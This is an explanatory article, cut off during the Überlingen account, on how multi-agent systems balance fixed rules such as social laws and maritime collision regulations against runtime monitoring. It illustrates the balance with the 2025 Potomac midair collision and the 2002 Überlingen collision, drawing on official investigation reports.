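# How multi-agent AI systems divide safety between fixed rules and runtime monitoring

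## Two ways to keep agents from colliding

A multi-agent system is a group of machines or programs that each choose their own actions while sharing a space, equipment or data. Examples include aircraft over a city, robots in a warehouse and software agents editing the same files. Each agent can do its own job well and still disrupt another's, as when two planned paths cross or one robot takes the part that another was about to pick up. Designers have two basic ways to prevent this. A fixed rule is a constraint on behaviour set before the agents meet, such as a one-way route, an order of priority or a ban. Runtime monitoring means observing the other agents, or the system as a whole, during operation and reacting to what they do. Most working systems use both, but they differ in how much they rely on each.

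*Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (Fernandez, Probine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference a rule can make with a grid of four squares. A blue agent starts in the north-west corner and a red agent in the south-east, and each earns a point for reaching the other's starting corner. Both move at the same time, one square per move. If they land on the same square, they stay stuck there and earn nothing. Blue can first move east or south, and red can first move north or west, so two of the four combinations end in a collision. An agent that has to allow for the worst the other might do can't guarantee itself any points. If a rule allows both agents to move only clockwise, blue goes east and then south while red goes west and then north. They are in opposite corners after each move, and both reach their goals in two moves. An anticlockwise rule would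 work just as well if both agents followed it, and neither agent needs to see the other under either rule.

Agents could instead try to avoid collisions by watching each other. But if each is programmed to stay put until the other commits to a move, neither ever moves. This is a deadlock, a state in which agents wait for one another and none can go on. Deadlocked agents don't collide, but they don't get anything done either, so engineers treat safety (nothing bad happens) and liveness (every agent eventually makes progress) as separate requirements.

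Fixed rules can fail in the same way. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, note that a ban on all movement would prevent every collision, and would also keep every robot from its destination. They warn too that the familiar rule of giving way to whoever comes from the right soon produces deadlocks among robots that apply it naively. (Picture four robots reaching the four sides of a crossing together. Each has another on its right, so all four wait.)

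### Social laws

Shoham and Tennenholtz gave the theory of fixed rules its standard form. They defined a social law as a set of restrictions on all agents, designed in advance so that each can pursue its goal without interference. They had in mind a plan to fill a new building at Stanford with about 100 mobile robots, which members of the department would program individually. One programmer could in principle write the code for all 100 and work out every interaction, but no single person was going to control them all, and each new robot would mean reprogramming the rest. Or everybody could program as they pleased and leave the robots to resolve conflicts as they arose, through a central controller or by negotiation. But the controller might be "deluged by pleas", or the robots might have to negotiate at every step. A law such as "keep to the right of the path" prevents head-on meetings and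 leaves each programmer free to plan everything else. Shoham and Tennenholtz also worked out complete traffic laws for robots on a grid.

They define a social law as a set of constraints, with at most one for each action. Each constraint pairs an action with a condition and forbids the action in every state where the condition holds. The designer lists the states that an agent may need to reach, such as a robot's possible destinations. A law is useful if an agent always has a permitted plan that is certain to get it from any state on that list to any other, whatever the other agents do within the law. Each extra constraint makes the other agents more predictable, but it may also forbid an action that the agent needs. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998), in *Minimal Social Laws*, therefore looked for useful laws with as few constraints as possible, which leave an agent the most room to change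 its behaviour when its abilities or aims change.

Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law is, in general, NP-complete in the number of states an agent can be in. A computer can quickly check whether a proposed law works, but no known method finds one quickly in every large case. Their proof starts from a standard hard puzzle, in which each variable in a long formula must be set to true or false so that every clause is true. They turn each clause into a step that an agent has to take, and each way of satisfying the clause into an action that works only if the law bans the opposite action. Choosing the bans is then the same task as solving the puzzle, because a ban that makes one step possible may make another impossible.

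This matters less than it might seem, because the designer solves the problem once, before any agent moves, and can take a long time to do it. The problem also becomes tractable when an agent's state divides into a small number of separate parts, such as its location and arm position, and only a few laws apply to each part. But if the system changes, for example because new kinds of agent keep arriving, the designer has to start again.

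Some goals cannot be met by a rule that never changes. *Normative Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Ruan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a producer that makes one item at a time and two customers that both keep asking for it. If a standing rule forbids serving one of the customers, that customer never gets the item. With no rule, the producer might serve the same customer forever. A rule that the customers take turns solves the problem. This rule is still fixed in advance, but what it permits depends on what has happened so far, so something in the system has to keep track of whose turn it is. Rules like this are also harder to design. Deciding whether a set of them can meet a given goal is EXPTIME-complete, meaning that in the worst cases any method takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the system.

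The more serious weakness is that a social law protects agents only if all of them obey it. On the four-square grid, a red agent that goes anticlockwise runs into a law-abiding blue agent on the first move, and blue can't avoid the collision because it isn't watching. Shoham and Tennenholtz openly assumed that every agent obeys and left rogue agents for later. Tennenholtz (1998) addressed them with "stable" social laws, which are irrational for an agent to break. Other researchers have studied how to punish offenders, or how to measure the number of violations a set of norms can withstand before it stops working.

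A machine that obeys the rules can still slip or brake late, so Fernandez and colleagues extend social laws to environments where an action has several possible results with known odds, and where agents collect a score instead of simply reaching a goal or failing to. Their measure starts from E, the score an agent could expect if all the others followed some default behaviour, such as standing still. Planning under this assumption takes little computation. With ten agents and four moves each, an agent that plans as if alone weighs 4 actions at every step, while a planner that allows for everybody faces 4 to the power of 10, which is over a million combinations. Because the others won't in fact stand still, the measure then considers what each agent earns when all of them carry out plans that are best under this assumption at the same time. If every agent is guaranteed at least a fraction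 α (alpha) of its own E, the system is α-robust. An α of 0.9 means that an agent that plans as if it were alone gives up at most a tenth of what it expected.

To compute α, they collect all the moves that are optimal for each agent alone and find the combination of those moves that is worst for one agent. They divide that agent's result by its E and repeat this for every agent. The lowest ratio is α. The guarantee holds only if all agents obey the law and plan this way, so it doesn't cover rogue agents.

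An agent is guaranteed α multiplied by E, and strict laws lower E, so a designer shouldn't just choose the law with the highest α. Fernandez and colleagues use the example of limiting driverless cars to 10 miles per hour, which means very little goes wrong but every trip takes a very long time. In an invented example, a strict law with an α of 1 and an E of 40 guarantees 40 points, while a looser one with an α of 0.7 and an E of 80 guarantees 56.

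Their experiments, with two agents on a grid two squares deep and of varying length, show that the effect of a law depends heavily on the setting. When the agents swap corners with no law, each has many equally good routes and α is low. A clockwise law raises α to 1 as long as moves never go wrong. In further tests, slow moves carry twice the penalty of fast ones, but fast moves sometimes slip into the wrong square. There a law of "always go slow" helped two agents passing each other in opposite lanes when fast moves slipped 20 or 40 per cent of the time. It made no difference to two agents travelling side by side in the same direction. For agents swapping corners clockwise, it helped on short grids but did more harm than good on long ones, and where fast moves never slipped it only made things worse. These tests are too small to set a speed limit for real vehicles, but Fernandez and colleagues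 sensibly suggest a law that slows an agent down only when another is nearby. Following that law requires monitoring, because an agent has to know whether another is nearby.

### What monitoring costs

Monitoring takes time, and agents keep moving while it happens. An agent has to detect the other, decide what to do and do it, and the distance it needs is the closing speed multiplied by the total time this takes. Suppose it takes ten seconds. Two people walking towards each other at 1.5 metres per second close at 3 metres per second and need 30 metres. Two light aircraft approaching head-on at 120 knots each need more than 1.2 kilometres. The time budget runs from the moment a conflict can be detected to the moment it can no longer be avoided. If detection, decision and action take longer than that, even constant monitoring can't prevent the collision.

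Ships at night are a good example because the law sets how far away their lights must be visible. The U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland* requires a ship of 50 metres or more to have a white masthead light visible from at least six nautical miles, and red and green sidelights, which show which way the ship is heading, visible from at least three. If two such ships approach head-on at 15 knots each, the distance between them shrinks by half a nautical mile a minute. Each crew could see the other's masthead light 12 minutes before the ships met, and the sidelights six minutes before. At 25 knots each, those times fall to about seven minutes and under four. The crews have even less time to avoid a collision, because a large ship stays on its old course for a while after the helmsman turns the wheel.

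The other drawback is that the work grows quickly with the number of agents, because any pair might come into conflict and n agents form n(n−1)/2 pairs. Two agents make one pair and 10 make 45. For the 100 robots planned for the Stanford building, a central controller would have had to follow 4,950. Dividing the work among the robots helps only partly, because each robot must still watch 99 others and, in heavy traffic, deal with two or three of them at once.

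Fixed rules reduce the number of pairs to monitor. If a designer sorts 100 agents into ten lanes of ten that never cross, only agents in the same lane can meet, and the number of pairs drops from 4,950 to 450. Rules can also allow more time for monitoring, as when a speed limit makes agents approach each other more slowly. In practice, much of the benefit of fixed rules is that they make monitoring feasible.

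### Dividing the work: the rules at sea

Designers can divide the work of preventing collisions by time, authority or agent. Dividing it by time means planning routes or schedules that remove most conflicts before the agents set off, then using monitoring to deal with the rest. Dividing it by authority means deciding in advance which instruction takes priority when two conflict, for example when a standing rule requires one action and the view ahead suggests another. Dividing it by agent means deciding who must give way, so that one party manoeuvres while the other stays predictable.

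Mariners have long done all of this at once. Their rulebook is the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, which members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency, adopted in 1972. The regulations came into force in 1977.

Authorities do the planning on the chart. In busy waters, they mark out traffic separation schemes, which give ships going in opposite directions separate lanes. The first opened in the Dover Strait in 1967, on a voluntary basis, according to IMO's *Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, 1972 (COLREGs)*. Rule 10 requires ships using a scheme to follow the direction of their lane, and ships that have to cross to do so as nearly at right angles as practicable. A crew keeping to its lane must still follow the rest of the regulations. Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep a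 proper lookout at all times, by sight, hearing and all other available means. Rule 6 requires a speed at which the ship can still avoid a collision, given the visibility, the traffic and its own stopping distance. Rule 8 requires a crew that needs more time to assess the situation to lengthen its time budget by slowing down or stopping.

When two ships meet, the duty to move depends on how they meet and what kind of vessels they are. An overtaking vessel keeps clear of the one it overtakes. When two powered vessels cross, the one that has the other on its starboard (right-hand) side gives way. Powered vessels generally keep clear of sailing vessels, vessels engaged in fishing and any vessel that can't manoeuvre normally. Two powered vessels that meet head-on both turn to starboard and pass port side to port side, which would be the anticlockwise rule on the four-square grid. These rules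 still depend on monitoring, because a crew has to see the other vessel to know which rule applies. Under Rule 8, crews should also make their own manoeuvres easy to monitor by changing course enough for the other ship to notice at once and by avoiding a series of small changes.

Rule 17 covers the ship that doesn't have to give way, called the stand-on vessel. At first it must hold its course and speed so that the other crew can steer around it. If both ships dodged, they might turn into each other. The stand-on vessel may manoeuvre as soon as it becomes apparent that the other ship isn't taking proper action. Once the two are so close that the give-way vessel can't prevent a collision by its own action alone, the stand-on vessel must also do whatever will best help to avoid one. A crew can know which stage it has reached only by watching the other ship throughout. If the stand-on vessel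 manoeuvres early in a crossing, it should not turn to port for a ship on its own port side if circumstances allow, because a give-way vessel that turned to starboard late would then be turning the same way across the water.

The regulations are more than twenty years older than Shoham and Tennenholtz's paper, and they don't share its assumption that everyone obeys. Rule 2 also requires crews to take account of special circumstances that may require departing from the rules to avoid immediate danger, and following the rules to the letter doesn't excuse a crew that neglects the ordinary precautions of seamanship. An officer who holds course into a collision because the other ship should have turned can't use the right of way as a defense.

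All this depends heavily on human judgement, and ships without crews are now coming under the same regulations. A voluntary code for autonomous cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more took effect on 1 July 2026. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026) gives 2032 as the forecast date for a mandatory version to come into force. The final draft from February incorporated the collision regulations by reference, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships*. A program that steers by Rule 17 needs a definite test for when it becomes "apparent" that another ship isn't giving way. Officers judge this from experience, and the rule gives no distance or time for it.

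## The 2025 midair collision over the Potomac and the limits of looking out

Pilots have a duty much like the lookout rule at sea. In the United States, they must watch for other aircraft and steer clear of them whenever the weather allows, a principle known as see-and-avoid. Near busy airports, air traffic controllers also keep aircraft apart, but a controller can hand that job to a pilot who reports seeing the other aircraft. This procedure, called visual separation, was in effect on the night of 29 January 2025, when an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board.

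The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the U.S. agency that investigates aviation accidents, reconstructs both flights almost to the second in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026). PSA Airlines was operating the jet, American Airlines flight 5342, from Wichita with 64 people on board. The helicopter, a Black Hawk with the callsign PAT25, had a crew of three. An instructor was giving its pilot her annual test in flying with night vision goggles.

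### A route that looked like a rule

The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path down the east bank of the river with a maximum altitude of 200 feet (61 metres). The jet was landing on runway 33, and planes approaching that runway cross the river and therefore the route. A helicopter at exactly 200 feet over the bank would pass about 75 feet (23 metres) below a plane on the normal glide path, according to *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, the analysis that NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy gave Congress in early 2026. The gap shrank if the helicopter drifted west or the plane came in low.

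The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs U.S. air traffic control, hadn't designed the helicopter routes to keep helicopters and planes apart. But the 200-foot ceiling was easy to mistake for a fixed rule that did, and three pilots from the helicopter's battalion told investigators they had understood it that way. According to the NTSB, the chart described the same altitudes as "recommended" in one place and "maximum" in another. It set no side boundaries for Route 4 and didn't show where planes approached the airport.

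Helicopter crews couldn't reliably stay below the ceiling anyway. A barometric altimeter calculates height from air pressure, and several small errors, each within tolerance, can add up to more than 100 feet. According to Homendy, investigators found an error of about 100 feet in three other helicopters from the same battalion, and PAT25's crew probably saw a similarly low reading. The aircraft collided at 278 feet, so the crew may well have believed they were just under 200. At a true height of 200 feet, they would have passed 78 feet below the point of impact, less than the altimeter's likely error. Army standards also allowed a pilot to stray 100 feet from the intended altitude. Of 523 helicopter flights along this part of the route in the 13 months up to the accident, 260 went above the maximum altitude at some point.

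After a near miss between a military helicopter and a regional jet in 2013, a group of the airport's controllers proposed moving Route 4 away from the runway 33 approach. Former members told the NTSB that the idea came up again later, but the route stayed where it was. The group also asked the FAA to mark the crossing as a "hotspot" on the helicopter chart. The charting office declined because it used hotspots only for traffic on the ground. FAA managers were supposed to review the chart every year, but the agency could produce no record that they had.

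A rule that no helicopter may pass while a plane is using runway 33 would have removed the conflict. An Army instructor told investigators that crews from the battalion waited north or south of the airport in that situation, but later said this wasn't a written procedure. Controllers could also order helicopters to wait, but they weren't required to.

### How the duty passed to the pilot

Without such a rule, somebody had to watch both aircraft. That evening one controller was handling both planes and helicopters. The tower's procedures called for a separate helicopter controller until 9:30 p.m. on weekdays but allowed the supervisor to combine the two positions. They had been combined since 3:40 p.m., although enough people were on duty to split them. The controller later said he had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes before the collision. Ninety seconds before it, he was handling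 12 aircraft. Planes and helicopters used different radio frequencies, so both crews could hear the controller but not each other.

Flight 5342 had been heading for runway 1, the main runway. About five minutes before the collision, the controller asked its crew to switch to runway 33, which would open a gap for planes waiting to take off. The crew agreed. Such requests were routine at the airport, but only 5 to 7 per cent of planes arriving from the south landed on runway 33, and some Army pilots had never encountered a plane landing there while flying Route 4.

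At 8:46:02 p.m., 1 minute and 57 seconds before the collision, the controller told PAT25 that a CRJ (the jet's model) was just south of the Wilson Bridge and "circling" to runway 33. The word "circling" did not come through on the helicopter's radio. The instructor replied almost at once that he had the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation. The controller approved the request at 8:46:10.

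At that moment, with the aircraft about 6.5 nautical miles apart, the helicopter crew became responsible for keeping the two aircraft separated. Under the FAA's procedures, pilot-applied visual separation begins when the controller approves a pilot's request for it, or when a pilot acknowledges an instruction to maintain it. The standard separation here was at least 1.5 miles horizontally or 500 feet vertically. Once visual separation began, no minimum distance applied, and the crew could decide how much room to leave.

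Because the two aircraft were converging, the controller still had to tell the jet's crew about the helicopter and say that it was maintaining visual separation. He also had to issue a safety alert if he saw the aircraft get dangerously close. The jet's crew never got the message about the helicopter. The controller told investigators that he had meant to go back to the jet, flight 5342, but turned to other aircraft first because he expected it to land before the helicopter reached its path.

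### Why nobody noticed the mistake

From the helicopter, flight 5342 was one of five planes coming up from the south in the dark, all points of light in a tight cluster near the horizon. Investigators looking through similar goggles from a nearby rooftop could see planes more than 16 miles away, as Homendy reports, but found it hard to tell which was closest to the bridge. The brightest light doesn't always belong to the nearest plane. The Board concluded that the instructor never positively identified flight 5342 and probably had the wrong plane in mind.

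The instructor would have given the same standard reply whether he was watching the right light or the wrong one, and the controller had no way to check which he was looking at. The pilot beside him was working hard to hold course and height in a gusty wind, and she had his prompt answer to rely on. The jet's crew couldn't hear the answer. If the instructor had picked out a plane bound for runway 1, he would have seen nothing alarming, because that plane was staying out of his way.

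The speed of the instructor's reply is the best evidence that something was wrong. About 46 minutes earlier, another controller had warned the same crew about a helicopter two miles away. According to the cockpit recording in the NTSB report, the pilot asked the instructor twice whether he could see it, and he said no both times. She waited 53 seconds before telling the controller they had it in sight. The crew had no such exchange near the airport. Another Army instructor admitted that he had sometimes requested visual separation from distant traffic before finding it, because he expected to see it within 20 seconds and might otherwise have to wait. The Board suspected that PAT25's instructor had the same habit. That seems likely, although he died in the collision and can't be asked.

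An automatic conflict alert went off in the tower 26 seconds before the collision, giving one more chance to catch the error. Controllers there heard these alerts often, and they looked and sounded the same however serious the conflict was. Research that Homendy cites estimates that 81 to 87 per cent of such alerts are nuisances. The controller still reacted within about six seconds, after finishing an exchange with another helicopter. He asked whether PAT25 had the CRJ in sight, then told the crew to pass behind it. Somebody in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked most of that instruction. The helicopter and the jet were 0.84 nautical miles apart when the instructor again said he had the aircraft in sight and again asked for visual separation, which the controller again approved.

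Six seconds before impact, the instructor told the pilot to come left, adding, "I think that's why he's asking". A left turn would have taken them farther from the planes bound for runway 1, so the instructor probably still thought the controller meant one of those, but the jet was to his left.

The controller's question could only establish whether the instructor believed he could see the jet. In a proper safety alert, the controller would have told each crew where the other aircraft was and which way to turn, or whether to climb or descend. The Board concluded that either crew could then have acted in time to avoid the collision. It also noted that a controller under pressure finds it easier to ask a short question than to issue a full alert.

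### What pilots can and can't see

The FAA estimates that even a pilot looking in the right direction needs about 12.5 seconds to identify an approaching aircraft, recognise that it is on a collision course, decide what to do, move the controls and wait for their own aircraft to respond. At a closing speed of 200 knots, or 103 metres per second, the two aircraft get 1.3 kilometres closer in that time.

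Test flights suggest that most pilots who have had no warning spot a conflicting aircraft only once it is within one or two nautical miles, according to Homendy. The table compares the time this leaves them with the 12.5 seconds they need.

| Closing speed | Distance covered in 12.5 seconds | Time left if first seen at 1 nautical mile | Time left if first seen at 2 nautical miles |
|---|---|---|---|
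| 200 knots | 1.3 km | 18 seconds | 36 seconds |
| 500 knots | 3.2 km | 7 seconds | 14 seconds |
| 900 knots | 5.8 km | 4 seconds | 8 seconds |

At a closing speed of 200 knots, a typical sighting leaves enough time to avoid a collision. At 500 knots only the earlier sightings do, and at 900 knots, roughly the closing speed of two airliners meeting head-on, none do. PAT25 and flight 5342 were closing at about 200 knots, so speed doesn't explain why they collided. The jet's pilots saw the helicopter about one second before impact, and the helicopter's crew apparently never saw the jet coming.

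In 1991, Alan Hobbs described many of the reasons for such failures in *Limitations of the See-and-Avoid Principle*, an Australian government report that the NTSB quotes at length. Pilots have other work to do, and later research found that they spend only 30 to 35 per cent of their time scanning outside. Window posts hide parts of the sky or leave them visible to only one eye. Human vision is sharp only in a small area at the centre, so pilots have to search the sky piece by piece, and most do it unsystematically.

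An aircraft on a collision course is the hardest to notice because it appears to stay still. If two aircraft fly straight at steady speeds towards a point they will reach together, the direction from one to the other never changes. Each pilot sees the other aircraft at a fixed spot on the windscreen, while traffic that will pass safely drifts across it. Human eyes detect moving objects much better than still ones, especially away from the centre of vision. The aircraft does appear to grow, but most of the growth comes too late. At a closing speed of 200 knots, an aircraft 20 metres across spans about 0.3 degrees of the view 40 seconds before impact, 0.9 degrees at 12.5 seconds and 11 degrees at one second.

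Darkness and city lights made it even harder for the crews over the Potomac to see each other's aircraft. The helicopter crew's goggles brightened the scene but showed only a 40-degree circle. During the last 33 seconds, the jet was to the left of that circle unless the instructor turned his head, and he was expecting traffic from the right. From the jet, the helicopter's lights blended into the city's until about ten seconds before impact, which was less than the 12.5 seconds the jet's pilots needed.

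People also look less carefully when they think somebody else is looking, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Adding a second person therefore doesn't double the chance of seeing something if each relies on the other. The jet's crew could hear the controller ask PAT25 about a CRJ and then approve visual separation. As Homendy points out, if they were listening, they had good reason to think that the helicopter crew could see them and would keep clear. Nothing on the recording shows whether they took this in. The pilot flying the helicopter probably relied on her instructor similarly.

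A warning tells pilots that there is something to find and can tell them where to look, but how much it helps depends on whether it leads them to the right aircraft. In field trials that Hobbs cited, traffic alerts made a search eight times as effective. He concluded that without alerts, see-and-avoid had "a limited place as a last resort" at low closing speeds. The instructor in PAT25 was alerted almost two minutes before the collision, but there were several lights where he was told to look, and the controller later called again without giving a direction.

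### The warnings the crews had

The jet carried the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft by their transponders and warns pilots of a threat. About 19 seconds before impact, it announced "Traffic, traffic". That left the pilots less than seven seconds to find the helicopter before the 12.5-second limit. The captain was turning the jet onto its final approach at about 450 feet, and the first officer was checking its path and watching a plane take off from runway 1. The spoken warning did not include the helicopter's direction, so one of them would have had to look down at a display before searching outside. PSA also trained its pilots not to manoeuvre on this kind of warning alone.

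TCAS can also order a climb or descent, and PSA's pilots were trained to obey such orders promptly. But it does not issue them below 900 feet during a descent, because its designers wanted to limit needless orders during normal operations near the ground. So the jet's pilots never got the one warning that would have told them what to do without their having to see the helicopter. They may not have known about this limit, since only one of five PSA pilots whom investigators questioned could give the correct height.

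Another technology, ADS-B, could have warned them earlier. ADS-B Out broadcasts an aircraft's position by radio, and ADS-B In receives the broadcasts of other aircraft. The FAA requires Out in the busiest airspace, with exceptions for sensitive military flights, but it did not require In. The Board simulated what a suitable ADS-B In display would have shown the jet's crew. According to Homendy, they would have received a first alert 59 seconds before the collision, announcing traffic at 12 o'clock, low and three miles away, and a second alert 35 seconds before the collision. The alerts would have come 40 and 16 seconds earlier than the TCAS warning.

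The helicopter wasn't broadcasting ADS-B, apparently because its transponder had been set up incorrectly. The Board found that this didn't contribute to the accident, since the jet had no receiver for it and the tower was tracking the helicopter by radar. The simulation of the jet's display also drew on TIS-B, a service that sends traffic information to aircraft from the ground. The helicopter crew had tablets that could have displayed an alert about the jet 48 seconds before the collision. But Army pilots rarely looked at their tablets on this demanding low-level route, and their helmets couldn't play the tablets' spoken warnings.

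Fifty-nine seconds is much longer than 12.5, but it would not have guaranteed a sighting, because the helicopter would still have been hidden among the city lights for most of that time. The display itself might have been more useful than the extra time, since it would have shown which way the helicopter was heading and given the crew a reason to question the controller or break off the landing.

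The Board's other simulations more strongly support giving pilots an order. When it tested ACAS Xa, a newer version of the jet's system, lowering the minimum altitude for climb and descend orders to 300 feet cut the risk of a near collision by more than 90 per cent. At the existing minimum, ACAS Xa would have given the crew a traffic warning about eight seconds earlier than TCAS did, but no order. A lower minimum could cause more false alarms as pilots are trying to land, and the Board asked the FAA to study the change before requiring it.

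### Why airports use visual separation

Visual separation lets an airport handle more traffic. If controllers at Reagan National had always kept helicopters and planes 1.5 miles or 500 feet apart, they would often have had to make helicopters wait or send planes around for another landing attempt. Each of those instructions takes radio time and the controller's attention. By Homendy's account, strict separation could have added to the workload and congestion that contributed to this accident. One former manager told the NTSB that the tower relied on pilots to apply visual separation "99% of the time" when separating helicopters from planes.

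Visual separation also usually works. A pilot who is watching the right aircraft can adjust at once, without waiting for a controller to notice a problem and get through on the radio. Between October 2021 and December 2024, planes and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically about 390 times a month, or roughly 15,000 times in all, without a collision. Not all of these encounters involved visual separation, and most of the aircraft would have missed each other anyway. The figure therefore doesn't show how many collisions pilots prevented, but it explains why controllers and pilots trusted the practice.

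That record also hid how thin the margins were. In an average month, five or six helicopters on Routes 1 and 4 came within 500 feet of an arriving or departing plane. Each time nothing happened, a quick "in sight" seemed good enough. Homendy calls this "normalization of deviance", the gradual acceptance of shortcuts that haven't yet caused harm. The tower routinely used visual separation both on clear days with one other aircraft in view and at night with five lights in a row, although the second case is much harder to defend.

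### The cause and the response

The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failures first in its statement of probable cause. The agency had placed a helicopter route close to a runway approach, failed to review it regularly and failed to act on recommendations to reduce the risk. The Board also attributed the collision to the air traffic system's "overreliance on visual separation", the helicopter crew's failure to apply it effectively, the tower team's high workload and loss of awareness, and the Army's failure to make sure its pilots knew about altimeter errors. It listed the limits of the warning systems on both aircraft as a contributing factor.

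The Board made 50 new recommendations. One would require every aircraft that must carry ADS-B Out to carry ADS-B In as well, with a traffic display and audible alerts. Another would extend this to military aircraft in the same airspace. The Board also wants the FAA to design helicopter routes with vertical separation from approach and departure paths, and to train all controllers to recognize when visual separation is too risky.

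The FAA changed the fixed rules first. It restricted the airspace immediately after the accident, and in March 2025 it removed the part of Route 4 that crossed the runway 33 approach. It also banned using runway 33 during certain helicopter operations and cut the limit on good-visibility landings from the south from 36 an hour to 30. On ADS-B In, the agency had said in November 2024 that existing requirements were adequate, but at the Board's hearing the following summer, a senior FAA official supported requiring it wherever ADS-B Out is already compulsory.

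In early 2026, Homendy presented the Board's analysis to a congressional committee before the full report came out. By then the FAA had told the Board that it had studied helicopter traffic around the airport in depth and changed the route chart again, but it had not yet given the Board the study.

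## The 2002 Überlingen collision and automatic collision avoidance

The pilots of flight 5342 were too low to get a climb or descend order from TCAS. On 1 July 2002, two crews cruising over southern Germany did get such orders, one to climb and the other to descend. One crew obeyed, but the other followed an air traffic controller who had told it to do the opposite of what TCAS ordered. The aircraft collided near Überlingen, on Lake Constance, 36 seconds after the TCAS orders, and all 71 people on board died.

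A Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev 154 was flying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and a DHL Boeing 757 with two pilots aboard was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels. Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet on paths that crossed at right angles. Controllers in Zurich handled that part of German airspace. The account below follows *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), in which Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation (BFU) reconstructed what happened in the cockpits and the control room.

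### How TCAS works

TCAS doesn't depend on ground radar or controllers, so it can catch a conflict they have missed. *Introduction to TCAS II Version 7.1*, a 2011 FAA handbook, describes how it tracks other aircraft. A modern transponder broadcasts its aircraft's unique address once a second. When a TCAS unit on another aircraft picks up the address, it sends a radio query, and the transponder replies with its altitude. The unit calculates the distance from the time the reply takes and gets the direction from its antenna. It repeats the query every five seconds at long range and every second as the aircraft get closer. It can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

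The unit uses successive replies to calculate how fast the aircraft are closing, then divides the distance by that rate to estimate the time to their closest approach. Five nautical miles at 600 knots gives 30 seconds, while the same distance at 100 knots gives three minutes, so the designers chose time rather than distance as the main trigger. The estimate is unreliable when aircraft close very slowly. Two that are half a mile apart and closing at 10 knots also have three minutes, but a slight turn could bring them together almost at once. TCAS therefore also reacts whenever another aircraft comes within a fixed distance. It applies similar tests to height.

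Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, the traffic alert comes about 48 seconds before the predicted closest approach, and the order to climb or descend, called a resolution advisory, comes at about 35 seconds. These times are shorter at lower altitudes to reduce needless alerts. The traffic alert only tells pilots to look for the other aircraft and prepare for a possible resolution advisory.

To choose an order, the unit projects the other aircraft's path and calculates the vertical gap that would result if its own aircraft climbed or descended. Both calculations assume that the pilot reacts within five seconds and reaches 1,500 feet per minute. The unit picks the direction with the larger gap, but avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can get enough room without doing so. Enough room is 300 to 700 feet, depending on altitude, according to slides the FAA prepared for a 2024 meeting.

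If both aircraft have TCAS, the first unit to choose a direction sends the other a message ruling out that direction, so if one chooses "climb", the other can issue only downward orders. Usually one unit detects the threat slightly earlier and chooses first. If both choose the same direction at once, the unit with the higher transponder address reverses its choice. Either aircraft can climb as long as the other doesn't, and this fixed rule settles which one does, serving the same purpose as the agreed direction of travel on the four-square grid.

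But the exchange only coordinates the orders, and a crew may not follow its order. If one crew ignores its order and flies level, the other can still open a gap, though it may have to manoeuvre harder. A crew that does the opposite of its order climbs or descends with the aircraft that obeys, so the gap may never open.

### One controller, two screens

Two controllers were on the night shift in Zurich. At about 11:15 p.m. local time, one went to rest in a lounge, as night staff had done for years with management's knowledge. The other had to roll his chair between two workstations, each with its own radio frequency. He used one to talk to the Tupolev and the Boeing and the other to guide a delayed Airbus into Friedrichshafen. Neither controller had known about the Airbus when the first one went to rest.

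The controller was handling only three aircraft, compared with 12 for the Reagan National controller, but they needed attention in two places and the equipment around him was only partly working. Technicians were changing the computer system that night and had put the radar into a fallback mode. This removed the visual conflict warning, which should appear two minutes before aircraft get too close. Nobody had told the controller that he would lose it. An audible warning still worked and went off 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room heard it.

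The technicians had also switched off the main telephone lines to neighbouring centres, with his consent. The backup system was faulty, and he tried seven times to reach Friedrichshafen on it. Controllers in Karlsruhe got a conflict alarm on their own radar more than two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to phone Zurich. They could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but the rules required them to coordinate first with the controller responsible, whom they couldn't reach. The BFU thought they were right not to broadcast, because a warning from an outside centre would have caused confusion and probably wouldn't have prevented the collision. The main lines were working again 55 seconds before impact, but nobody told the Zurich controller that either, and he didn't answer the calls that then came through.

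The controller could have seen the conflict five minutes before the collision, when the Tupolev's crew first called him and gave their altitude. The Boeing had just levelled off at the same height, 64 nautical miles away. To keep the aircraft 1,000 feet apart with a normal descent, he needed to tell the Tupolev's crew to descend at least 103 seconds before the collision, but he told them only 43 seconds before it.

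### The last 50 seconds

| Seconds to collision | Distance (nautical miles) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.9 | TCAS traffic alert | TCAS traffic alert |
| 43 | 8.5 | Controller begins telling the crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | |
| 36 | 7.1 | Pilot pushes the nose down; TCAS orders a climb | TCAS orders a descent; the captain starts one about two seconds later |
| 29 | 5.7 | Controller repeats his instruction; the crew acknowledges it | |
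| 22 | 4.3 | | TCAS orders a faster descent; the captain complies |
| 13 | 2.5 | | Crew reports "TCAS descent" to Zurich |
| 8 | 1.5 | TCAS orders a faster climb | |
| 0 | 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The controller's instruction to descend reached the Tupolev's crew seven seconds before the TCAS order to climb, and the aircraft was already starting down when the TCAS order came. A copilot with no official duties on the flight pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb. The instructor, who was in command, answered that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot asked, "Descend?" The controller then repeated his instruction because nobody had acknowledged it, and the discussion stopped.

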